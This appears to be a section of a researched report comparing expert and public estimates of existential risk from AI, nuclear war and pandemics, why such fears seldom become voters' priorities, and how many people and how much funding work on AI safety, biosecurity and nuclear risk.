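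The specialists agree much more about AI. Ord, the tournament's experts and the superforecasters all put it well above nuclear war as a threat to humanity's survival, while the American public in 2025 put it below nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and asteroids. This gap is the best support for Wiener in any of the surveys, because AI is the hazard with the least history behind it. The comparison is rough, because the specialists gave their figures several years before the poll. The poll also came a year before the public warnings of September 2026, and people might rank AI higher today.

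### Artificial intelligence

The best-known figures on AI researchers' views come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions stayed the same in the first three rounds, which makes it possible to track changes over time. In the October 2023 round, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

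The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that round, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Researchers therefore disagree a great deal about the danger, which the median of 5% doesn't show. That figure is also three years old, and AI has advanced considerably since.

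Kestin and Soares put a nearly identical question to people attending a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend a talk on such a book are not typical of the public, and the question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Attendees who already knew a lot about the subject started with much the same estimates as those who knew little. After the talk, 60% of those with little prior knowledge raised their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts did.

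The table shows the median answers wherever researchers asked two or more groups the same question, or nearly the same one.

| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 (asked in 1997) | 29% | – | 30% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 (asked in 2024) | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Humanity goes extinct by 2100 (asked in 2022) | 6% | 1% | – |
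| AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment (asked in 2023 and 2026) | 5% | – | About 50%, at the Harvard talk |

The specialists were not clearly more worried than the laypeople in any of these comparisons. The superforecasters were the least worried group whenever they took part.

The public is clearly more worried than the experts about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of AI experts. But people have already experienced AI's everyday harms. Wiener would expect the public to worry more than experts about such harms, so Pew's result is compatible with his theory.

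Experts also differ in which AI risks worry them. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading one another's reasons. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The five they expected to do the most severe harm were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. An expert who worries about false information may have little in common with one who worries about an AI system that designs weapons, even though both appear in surveys as concerned experts.

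The same experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments carry on as usual, and a 21.5% chance from dangerous capabilities. "Catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can do that much financial damage. These figures are therefore less alarming than they look beside the 5% from the 2023 survey. An expert could put the chance of such a catastrophe at one in five and still think human extinction practically impossible.

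### Why the polls and the forecasts are hard to compare

The 73% of Americans who were concerned that AI could threaten human survival can't be compared directly with the researchers' median estimate of 5%, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability. If 100 people each thought there was a 5% chance that AI would end humanity, their median would be 5%, but all 100 might tell a pollster that they were concerned. If 40 of them instead put the chance at 90% and the other 60 put it at zero, the median would drop to zero, even though 40% of the group would be very worried.

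Stronger wording doesn't solve the problem either. Among US voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and we can assume "likely" means a chance of at least 50%. When AI researchers were asked in 2023, half of them answered 5% or more, and the mean was 16.2%. If *p* is the share of researchers who answered 50% or more, the mean is lowest when they all answered exactly 50%, the rest of the top half answered 5%, and the bottom half answered zero. That mean is 50*p* + 5(0.5 − *p*), which reaches 16.2 when *p* is about 0.30, so the share can't have been higher than about 30%. It was almost certainly well below that, because real answers are very unlikely to follow this pattern. But the median and mean alone don't rule out that the same share of researchers as voters thought extinction likely.

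People also mean different things by the same words. Williams and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Asking for numbers avoids this problem, but the answers can depend on the format. In a public survey connected with the Persuasion Tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. Most people probably don't have a number for human extinction in mind, so they take a hint from the form of the question. A member of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters, but this was a personal opinion that the tournament had not tested.

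The fairest comparison available is probably between shares of each group. Between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and 38% of Americans were "very concerned" in the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll. If a 10% chance of extinction is enough to make someone very concerned, the two groups could be about equally worried. The 2026 polls therefore don't prove that the public fears extinction by AI more than researchers do, but they are evidence against the idea that people barely worry about a catastrophe because it has never happened.

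### Who counts as an expert?

Wiener's prediction treats experts as one group, but whether they worry more than the public depends on which experts we ask. People who think a danger is negligible rarely spend their careers on it, so a survey of specialists in existential risk would find a lot of concern even if they had learned nothing from their research. We therefore can't treat their concern as the independent judgment of people who started out neutral, though they may still be right, since a person can have good reasons for entering a field.

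The Persuasion Tournament probably had this problem. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider existential risk a top priority. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that humanity could soon die out.

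Williams and colleagues took more care over this in their nuclear study. They required at least five years' relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. They also asked people to nominate two others who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. They wrote directly to 514 specialists, and 110 people completed the first survey, so those with strong opinions may still have been more likely to take part.

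AI researchers enter their field mainly because they are good at computer science, and most of them don't work on safety. They are therefore less self-selected by their views on extinction than safety specialists are. But they have a different bias, because few people want to believe that their own work might kill everyone. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could push researchers' estimates down, while a better grasp of the technical difficulties could push them up. Researchers who publish on machine learning also aren't necessarily experts on how societies respond to a crisis.

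Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy, so they seem the most neutral judges, and their low estimates deserve some weight. But their record covers short-term questions, mostly over a few months and at most a couple of years, and no one has a record of forecasting human extinction. People who are good at short-term forecasting tend to assume that things will carry on much as before. That assumption usually works well, but it would fail badly in the kind of unprecedented event Wiener has in mind.

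Officials are elected or appointed, and may have no opinion about a danger until they become responsible for it. They then depend on what specialists tell them, and a specialist's estimate can easily change meaning as it is passed on. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success. They described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good.

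## Why is a feared risk so seldom a priority?

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered US voters, who answered between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both.

In this poll, roughly 7% of the voters who expected AI to cause human extinction made it a priority, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters, and rounding could account for the difference. Expecting extinction was almost unrelated to making AI a voting issue. About two-thirds of those who prioritised AI didn't think extinction was likely, so presumably they were worried about jobs or some other effect.

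The magazine's headline went too far in describing the quarter of voters as people who "don't care". The question allowed only two issues, so someone who ranks AI third, behind rent and a parent's medical bills, may still care a great deal about it.

### How AI, nuclear war and pandemics rank

AI ranks even lower when people have to think of it themselves. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 US adults to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country "today". The government and poor leadership came first with 28%. Advances in computers and technology, the category that would include AI, rounded to zero in every month from January to July except April, when it reached 1%.

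The other two hazards barely appear either. Diseases and viruses never reached 1% in those seven months. Gallup lists no category for nuclear war. The closest one, which covers war in general and fear of war, ranged from 1% to 5%. The word "today" in Gallup's question probably lowers all these figures, since a person can expect a catastrophe in ten years and still think the biggest problem today is the government.

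The limit on how many problems people can name doesn't fully explain why they seldom mention these risks. When AP-NORC (2025) asked people in December to name up to five problems for the government to work on in 2026, AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics were not among the ten most common answers.

AI looked more important in the polls before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which followed the public warnings of September. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of the 1,119 adults in an AP-NORC survey on 8–12 October counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a guide to the elections in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, reports that AI regulation was among the leading factors in a September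 poll by Emerson.

| What people had to do | Who answered, in 2026 | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem, unprompted | 1,200 US adults, July | Rounds to zero (all computers and technology) |
| Choose their top two issues | 3,008 registered voters, May–June | 6% |
| Say which issues are among the most important in their vote | 1,119 US adults, October | 35% |

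The October shares for the economy, the cost of living, health care, Iran and AI add up to 337%, so the average person named at least three issues, and the last two rows are not good evidence of a sixfold rise in four months. Even with several choices per person, AI came well behind the other four. Some of the difference between the rows may be a real change, since Gizmodo reported on a poll that placed AI 29th out of 39 issues but found it rising in importance faster than any other.

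The Iran figure isn't a good measure of how salient nuclear war is, even though many Americans worry about an Iranian bomb. The war also made fuel more expensive, so a voter who names Iran may be thinking about gas prices. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were very concerned about gas and energy prices rose from 43% in January, before the war, to 74% by early October.

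In the April edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staffers, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Politicians whose staff tell them this have little electoral reason to spend time on extinction risk, however many of their voters fear it.

### Numbness to large numbers

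Mass numbing, which Wiener partly blames for the neglect of catastrophes, might help to explain these rankings. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues looked for it by asking participants to imagine running a foundation with $10 million to give to a medical research institute. Participants said how many lives the institute's treatment would have to save to deserve the grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 when it killed 290,000. In effect, participants would pay about $1,100 to save a life in the first case and $100 in the second.

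They seem to have judged the treatment partly by the proportion of victims it saved. That habit is a problem for anyone trying to prevent extinction, because lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point sounds like a 1% improvement, even though it would save about 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive now.

Numbness to large numbers can't by itself explain why people rank existential risk so low. Eight billion deaths may not feel a thousand times worse than eight million, but should still feel worse than expensive petrol.

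### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and humanity might still have a very long history ahead. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether other people agree, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity instead of 99%. Their studies had 2,507 participants in the United States and Britain.

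Most participants disagreed with Parfit. They thought extinction was bad and that people should prevent it, but in the American sample only 23% considered the step from 80% dead to 100% dead worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead. The share rose to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and to 44% when the victims were zebras. These results suggest that participants focused on the people who would suffer and die, and thought about the loss of later generations mainly when the catastrophe killed no people.

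When the researchers told participants to consider the long-term consequences, about half found extinction uniquely bad. The share was 77% when the researchers also said that humanity would otherwise go on to a far better future. So the public does not firmly reject Parfit's view. Most people just don't think about the distant future unless someone brings it up, which pollsters and election campaigners rarely do.

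This result helps explain why specialists and the public differ more than it explains why people fear a risk without making it a priority. A specialist who agrees with Parfit has a reason that most laypeople lack to rank extinction above every other disaster. But a voter who sees little difference between losing 80% of humanity and losing all of it should still consider both far more important than inflation, so there must be another reason the voter doesn't rank them that way.

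### Feeling that nothing can be done

One possible reason is a sense of helplessness. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, asked people how good they would feel about helping a child in need. Participants expected to feel less good when they also saw children they could not help, even though their help would have done the first child just as much good. If thinking about people they cannot help can make an effective donation feel less rewarding to donors, it may well discourage somebody from writing to a politician about a danger to eight billion people.

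*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) offers some evidence of this. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want to mobilise the public against AI risks, and they examined why earlier warnings had not done so. They used focus groups and a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents saw AI and technological change as things that happen to them. Even people who were very worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

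A worried voter may do nothing because they feel helpless, because they are free-riding (they think the work could succeed but leave it to others), or because they trust somebody competent to deal with the danger, as most people trust the fire service. The polls don't distinguish between these reasons. The third is less plausible for AI than for fire, because Americans have little trust in AI companies.

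Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people turn away from messages about extinction to avoid reminders of their own death. This explanation seems weaker. It comes from terror management theory, and when 21 laboratories repeated one of that theory's classic experiments for *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022), they did not find the effect. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves mention a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that moved many viewers. They answer that its audience knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is a fair answer, but it means that personal memories mattered more than any reluctance to think about death.

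### Answers that cost nothing

Another possibility is that some people who tell a pollster humanity is doomed don't really believe it, which would make the gap smaller than it looks. Saying so has no consequences for them, and it is a way to express dislike of AI companies or general gloom about the world.

This happens with other subjects too. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Americans factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. Paying some participants a small amount for each correct answer cut the gap between the parties by more than half, so many people had evidently been giving answers that favored their party while knowing, or suspecting, that those answers were wrong.

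Bets can't show how seriously people take the risk of extinction, because nobody would survive to collect the winnings. Economists have instead looked for costly behaviour. A person who expects to die in a nuclear war has less reason to save for old age, and Joel Slemrod reported in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) that Americans saved less in periods when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight. The correlation is only suggestive, because many other things affect saving, but it is some evidence that fear of nuclear war changed how people behaved.

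For AI, the overlap in The Argument's poll fits quite well with the idea that people answer without much thought. If the 27% had all thought hard about extinction and concluded that it was likely, we might expect many more than one in fourteen of them to rank AI in their top two. But the same pattern would appear if people felt helpless, or if a danger stays theoretical until people notice its effects in their own lives, which is the explanation the magazine's analysts prefer. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

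### The issue-attention cycle

If The Argument's analysts are right, opinion could change quickly once a danger became real. This happened with the coronavirus. In April 2020, nearly half of Americans named it when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem. Six years later, the share naming diseases or viruses again rounded to zero.

The economist Anthony Downs described this kind of rise and fall as a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972).

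1. Before the public notices, the problem exists and alarms some experts or interest groups.
2. A dramatic event makes the public discover the problem, and people are both alarmed and confident that society can solve it.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, in money or in things they would have to give up.
4. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a new issue arrives.
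5. The problem enters a long period of low attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought the last stage differs from the first because the agencies, programmes and policies that governments set up during the burst of attention usually carry on working after the public has moved on. A period of widespread alarm can therefore leave behind a small group of people whose job is to deal with the problem and a public that seldom thinks about it. In that case, the problem's low salience would follow an earlier success in getting institutions to work on it.

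The cycle is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Downs gave no length for any stage, and almost any issue that gains and then loses public attention will fit. He was also writing about problems such as poverty and racism, which already hurt a minority of people and which the majority could forget because they didn't suffer from them. Extinction by AI or an engineered pathogen has no victims yet. The issue could stay in the first stage, with alarmed experts and an uninterested public, until an accident or an attack. If the first such event caused extinction, there might be no later stages.

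### The finite pool of worry

Downs assumed that a new issue pushes out an old one. The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed something similar about emotions in 1991, and Elke Weber later applied it to climate change. According to this hypothesis, people have a "finite pool of worry", so becoming more worried about one danger makes them less worried about others. A voter anxious about rent would then have little worry to spare for nuclear war.

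Covid-19 gave researchers a good chance to test whether worry is finite, because nearly everyone acquired a large new worry at the same time. If it were, concern about climate change should have fallen sharply. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 UK residents about climate change in April 2019 and returned to the same people in June 2020. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* reports little evidence of such a fall, and the participants considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid.

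Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), including Weber herself, examined worry and attention separately in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*. As Covid took up more attention, climate change received less. But people who became more worried about Covid tended to become more worried about climate change too.

These results fit the polls on extinction well. Americans can say in the same survey that they are concerned about nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI and an alien invasion, because worrying about one threat doesn't reduce their worry about another. But attention and places in a list of top two issues are limited, and they tend to go to whatever is in the news or to everyday costs such as electricity bills. That would be enough to explain why people can fear extinction and still rank it low. They would have to stop attending to something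 else before extinction could rise in the ranking, and they are reminded of prices and wars every day.

The evidence is limited because both studies were about climate change, which was already familiar by 2020. A newer fear might be easier to displace. The same reasoning is still relevant to a dispute about AI.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In 2023, when warnings about extinction by AI first became prominent, several critics objected that these warnings would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. The AI researcher Deborah Raji, for example, argued that a science-fiction narrative was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately. Supporters of the warnings replied that there was room for both concerns, but neither side offered much evidence.

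In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, one group read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, another about harms it already causes, including discrimination and misinformation, and a third about its possible benefits.

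Headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of it but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Whatever they had read, they remained much more worried about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about a future threat to humanity's survival.

This is strong evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about the critics' main fear, that legislators and journalists would spend their limited time on the wrong problem. Hoes and Gilardi measured the worries of people who had just read some headlines, and the Covid research suggests that worry should persist but attention could still shift. A study of what parliaments debate or newspapers print would test the critics' main fear better.

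### Which warnings move people to act?

Campaigners face the same problem in practice, because they need people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

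Jobs came first, children second, and existential risk had the lowest score overall. The paper's abstract ranks existential risk last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The theme of weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though it is also about mass death. Perhaps a weapon is easier to picture than extinction in general. The researchers think current fears about global security may have helped, too.

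There are several reasons to be careful with this test. Campaigners from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and a firm called Blue State wrote the study while looking for a strategy, although they had no obvious interest in finding that extinction was a weak theme. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its score a lot, as a message about AI as a therapist did for mental health. The method gives only relative scores, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Nobody had to sign a petition or contact a representative, so choosing a message took as little effort as answering an opinion poll.

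The test also predates the AI warnings and incidents of 2026, which may have made extinction seem less abstract. That alone makes it worth repeating, but nothing in the autumn polls suggests that the order has reversed. Half of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%.

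Data centres may be the most concrete AI issue. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed building one in their community and 21% supported it, EconoTimes reports. In an October Gallup poll of registered voters, 30% said data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote. Climate change, the subject of decades of campaigning, got 29% in the same poll and came last of the 11 topics, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*.

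## Who works on these risks, and who pays?

Few voters rank these risks among their top concerns, so most of the work falls to paid specialists and their funders. Nobody keeps a register of either group. The available figures come from one person's spreadsheet, treaty bodies' documents and foundations' grant records, and are based on different definitions of the field.

### Counting AI safety workers

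About 1,100 people were working on AI safety in 2025, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). This figure is in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time count as one. Roughly 600 did technical work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying what happens inside them. The other 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

The author searched the web for organisations, with help from an AI research tool, and used their websites to estimate how many people worked on AI safety. Where only some of an organisation's staff did, the author guessed the fraction. The list has 70 technical groups, with 620 full-time equivalent staff (FTE) at those still active, and 45 other organisations with 489 FTE.

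Readers who worked at the listed organisations soon corrected some of the guesses. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in California, is listed at 10 FTE, but a member said the number was about 18. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed at 25, but a researcher there thought maybe a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from very advanced AI. Apart Research is listed twice, at 10 FTE and at 40. Several Chinese groups are missing.

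These errors matter less than a problem of definition. The 1,100 is in effect a count of people at organisations known for AI safety. An academic who works full time on AI safety, but doesn't use the label or belong to a group that does, may well be missing, so the figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

The list's count is probably much too low for the frontier developers. It gives Anthropic 40 full-time-equivalent staff, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 25, including governance staff. The companies declined to provide figures for the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), so the London business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles instead. It found 373 people working full time on safety at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Mint's reprint of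 the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, adds that 119 of them were at Anthropic.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again declined to give better ones. Anthropic argued that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, which is plausible but impossible for an outsider to check. But Glass.ai also counted people on temporary fellowships, people who report bugs for a reward, and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. Many of these people do work that has little to do with extinction.

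If we replace the 2025 list's 105 FTE for the three companies with Glass.ai's 373, the total rises to nearly 1,400. This check is rough because it mixes two definitions and two years, but it suggests that 1,100 is the right order of magnitude. Even if the true number were three times as high, the field would still be small, at about 3,300 FTE.

The number is growing, though perhaps not as fast as it seems. The same author estimated 400 FTE in 2022, 300 of them technical and 100 non-technical. Some of the rise to 1,100 comes from better searching, because about half of the 489 non-technical FTE on the 2025 list are at organisations founded before 2022. For technical work, the author fitted a growth rate of 21% a year. Extrapolating that rate gives about 750 technical FTE by late 2026.

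Work on making AI more capable may be growing faster than work on AI safety. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* guessed that it was growing 30–40% a year, noting that OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the number of machine learning papers roughly doubles every two years. If the guess is right, the number of safety researchers is growing, but their share of the people working on AI is shrinking.

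Governments employ about an eighth of the people on the 2025 list. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, has an estimated 75 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety, two-thirds of them technical. The European AI Office has 50. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has only 10, although most of the leading AI companies are American. These figures are the list's own estimates, not official totals.

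Headcounts also omit resources other than people. A safety researcher without enough computing power to run experiments still counts as one full-time equivalent. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give 20% of its computing power to a team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. Within a year, according to Mint, the company had dissolved the team and its two leaders had left.

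### 180,000 worried Americans for each worker

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so that is about 197 million people, or about 180,000 for each of the 1,100 AI safety workers counted worldwide in 2025.

The ratio depends heavily on who is counted. Counting only the 38% who were "very concerned" lowers it to about 93,000. Counting everyone who was concerned, but using the higher total of nearly 1,400 workers, gives about 143,000. The 197 million are all American while the workers are spread around the world, so including worried people in other countries would raise the ratio. Under any of these counts, concern about AI is very widespread, and at most a few thousand people work full-time on its risks.

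Widespread public concern doesn't show that the world needs 180,000 times as many AI safety workers, or even ten times as many. A town decides how many firefighters to hire by looking at how quickly a crew can reach a burning house and how many houses burn down, not by counting the residents who are afraid of fire. AI safety has no agreed measure of that kind, so nobody can say with confidence how much risk another hundred researchers would remove.

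Small teams sometimes solve very large problems. Olson complains that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff did most of its work on protein folding, while publicity made the project look like a much bigger part of the company. But their work won a share of a Nobel Prize. If controlling advanced AI is a similar problem, a few hundred good researchers might be enough. If it requires inspecting every data centre and checking every new model, as nuclear inspectors check reactors, 1,100 people are far too few, and most of the extra people needed are inspectors rather than scientists.

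### Biological weapons and pandemics

The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty under which 189 states have agreed never to develop or keep biological weapons, has the smallest staff in any of these fields. Its Implementation Support Unit in Geneva organises meetings, helps states carry out their obligations and collects their annual reports on laboratories and outbreaks, but there is no international organisation to put the treaty into practice. In 2022 the member states decided to increase the unit's staff from three people to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

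Chemical weapons have a dedicated agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In November 2025, it set its budget at €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The 2026 budget includes €33.2 million for verification, which means checking that states are keeping to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW plans to inspect chemical industry sites 210 times in 2026 and 241 times in 2027.

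The difference comes from the treaties' inspection rules and has little to do with how dangerous the weapons are. A chemical attack can kill everyone in a building or a village, but it can't spread from person to person around the world. The BWC Implementation Support Unit describes biological weapons as easier to develop, move and hide than other weapons of mass destruction. The chemical treaty provides for inspectors, whereas the biological treaty came into force in 1975 without any. Its member states have been discussing ways to verify compliance since 2023, but four people could not do the verification if the states agreed to it.

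Besides these four people, health ministries, hospitals, vaccine makers and military laboratories help protect the world from pandemics. If biosecurity is defined broadly to include preventing disease outbreaks and limiting their effects, the US government alone spent about $24 billion on it in 2023, and foundations around the world spend roughly $1 billion a year.

The foundation figure is a very rough estimate based on about 40 hours of work on annual reports and grant databases, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. It also depends on what counts as biosecurity. For example, it includes research into how ordinary germs cause disease, as well as work on influenza and antibiotic resistance.

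Most of the $1 billion goes to vaccines, disease surveillance and basic research on pathogens. Perhaps 4% or 5%, about $40 million or $50 million a year, goes to work aimed directly at catastrophes, such as preventing bioterrorism, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or developing better protective equipment. The total effort is probably larger, since a network that detects a new strain of flu early might also detect an engineered virus, though it could miss a pathogen designed to escape detection.

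### Nuclear weapons

Spending on nuclear weapons is hard to classify by purpose. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) compared US government spending of $63.4 billion a year with foundation spending of about $47 million a year on nuclear issues. Foundations were spending roughly one dollar for every $1,350 of government money. Per American adult, that is about 17 cents from foundations and $235 from the government.

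Most of the government money pays for having nuclear weapons. Whether it counts as effort against nuclear war depends on one's view of deterrence, which no accounting method will settle. A supporter would say that reliable weapons are the main reason nobody has started a nuclear war, so the $63.4 billion is the largest prevention budget in the world. A critic would say that the weapons themselves are the risk. Most people who work on nuclear policy probably hold some mixture of these views.

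Foundations pay for independent research, public education, training for young experts, and meetings and proposals that governments may not want to fund themselves. Toma, who has worked in peace and security philanthropy for many years, cites the Iran nuclear deal and New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, as successes to which outside experts contributed. She is not a neutral judge, because she was arguing for more donations, but her figures are useful and come from the Peace and Security Funders Group, which tracks the grants.

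Here is how the main sums compare. They come from different years, and the broadest ones are rough.

| Source of money | Amount per year | What it mostly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| US government, nuclear weapons | $63.4 billion | Building, keeping and operating the arsenal |
| US government, biosecurity | About $24 billion | Preventing disease outbreaks of any origin and limiting their effects |
| Foundations, biosecurity | About $1 billion | Vaccines, surveillance and basic research |
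| OPCW member states | €82.9 million | Inspections, cooperation and administration for chemical weapons |
| Foundations, nuclear issues | About $47 million before 2021 | Research, advocacy and training |
| Foundations, worst-case biology | About $40–50 million | Work aimed directly at biological catastrophes |

Private funders give about as much to prevent nuclear war as to prevent the worst pandemics. Each amount is smaller than the budget of the agency for chemical weapons, which do not threaten humanity's survival.

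### How the MacArthur Foundation left

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation in Chicago, a large donor, had supported work on nuclear risks for more than 40 years. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants worth $30 million over three years.

In 2015, MacArthur set a goal of ending the production of material usable in nuclear weapons and eliminating existing stocks by 2025. Its board accepted that its grantees had made a difference but decided "there was no longer a line of sight" to the goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. The association, a Washington group that MacArthur helped to fund, found the decision puzzling. It asked why, if the goal was out of reach, MacArthur didn't choose a better one instead of giving up on the whole subject.

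MacArthur had a reasonable case for setting a deadline, because a foundation that never leaves a field can't move money to places where it might do more good, and a deadline can force a decision. But the goal was extremely ambitious, since it depended on governments that were expanding their arsenals. Failing to meet it showed very little about whether the grants were reducing the chance of war. MacArthur also decided to leave the field before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and then had to carry out that decision while the danger was rising.

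MacArthur's nuclear grants averaged about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, close to a third of the $47 million total. The association's own figures fit this estimate, showing $104 million going to 87 organisations from 2014 until the announcement. MacArthur mattered even more to some of those organisations than its share of the total suggests. The Arms Control Association had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time employees and a budget of $1.6 million, $400,000 of which came from MacArthur. Toma found that the foundation also supported several groups with few other major donors.

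Toma expected a funding gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors interested in humanity's long-term future, planned to spend around $10 million a year on nuclear weapons issues. Funding seems to have fallen further than that. By early 2024, all philanthropic funding for nuclear security was perhaps $30 million a year, according to an informal estimate, more than a third below the earlier figure. The two estimates may not cover the same grants, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

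Other funders have since tried to rebuild the field. In April 2025 five of them announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Carnegie, a foundation that has had a nuclear programme since 1983, promised up to $4 million over two years. The others were Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The whole fund is about two-thirds of what MacArthur used to give in an average year.

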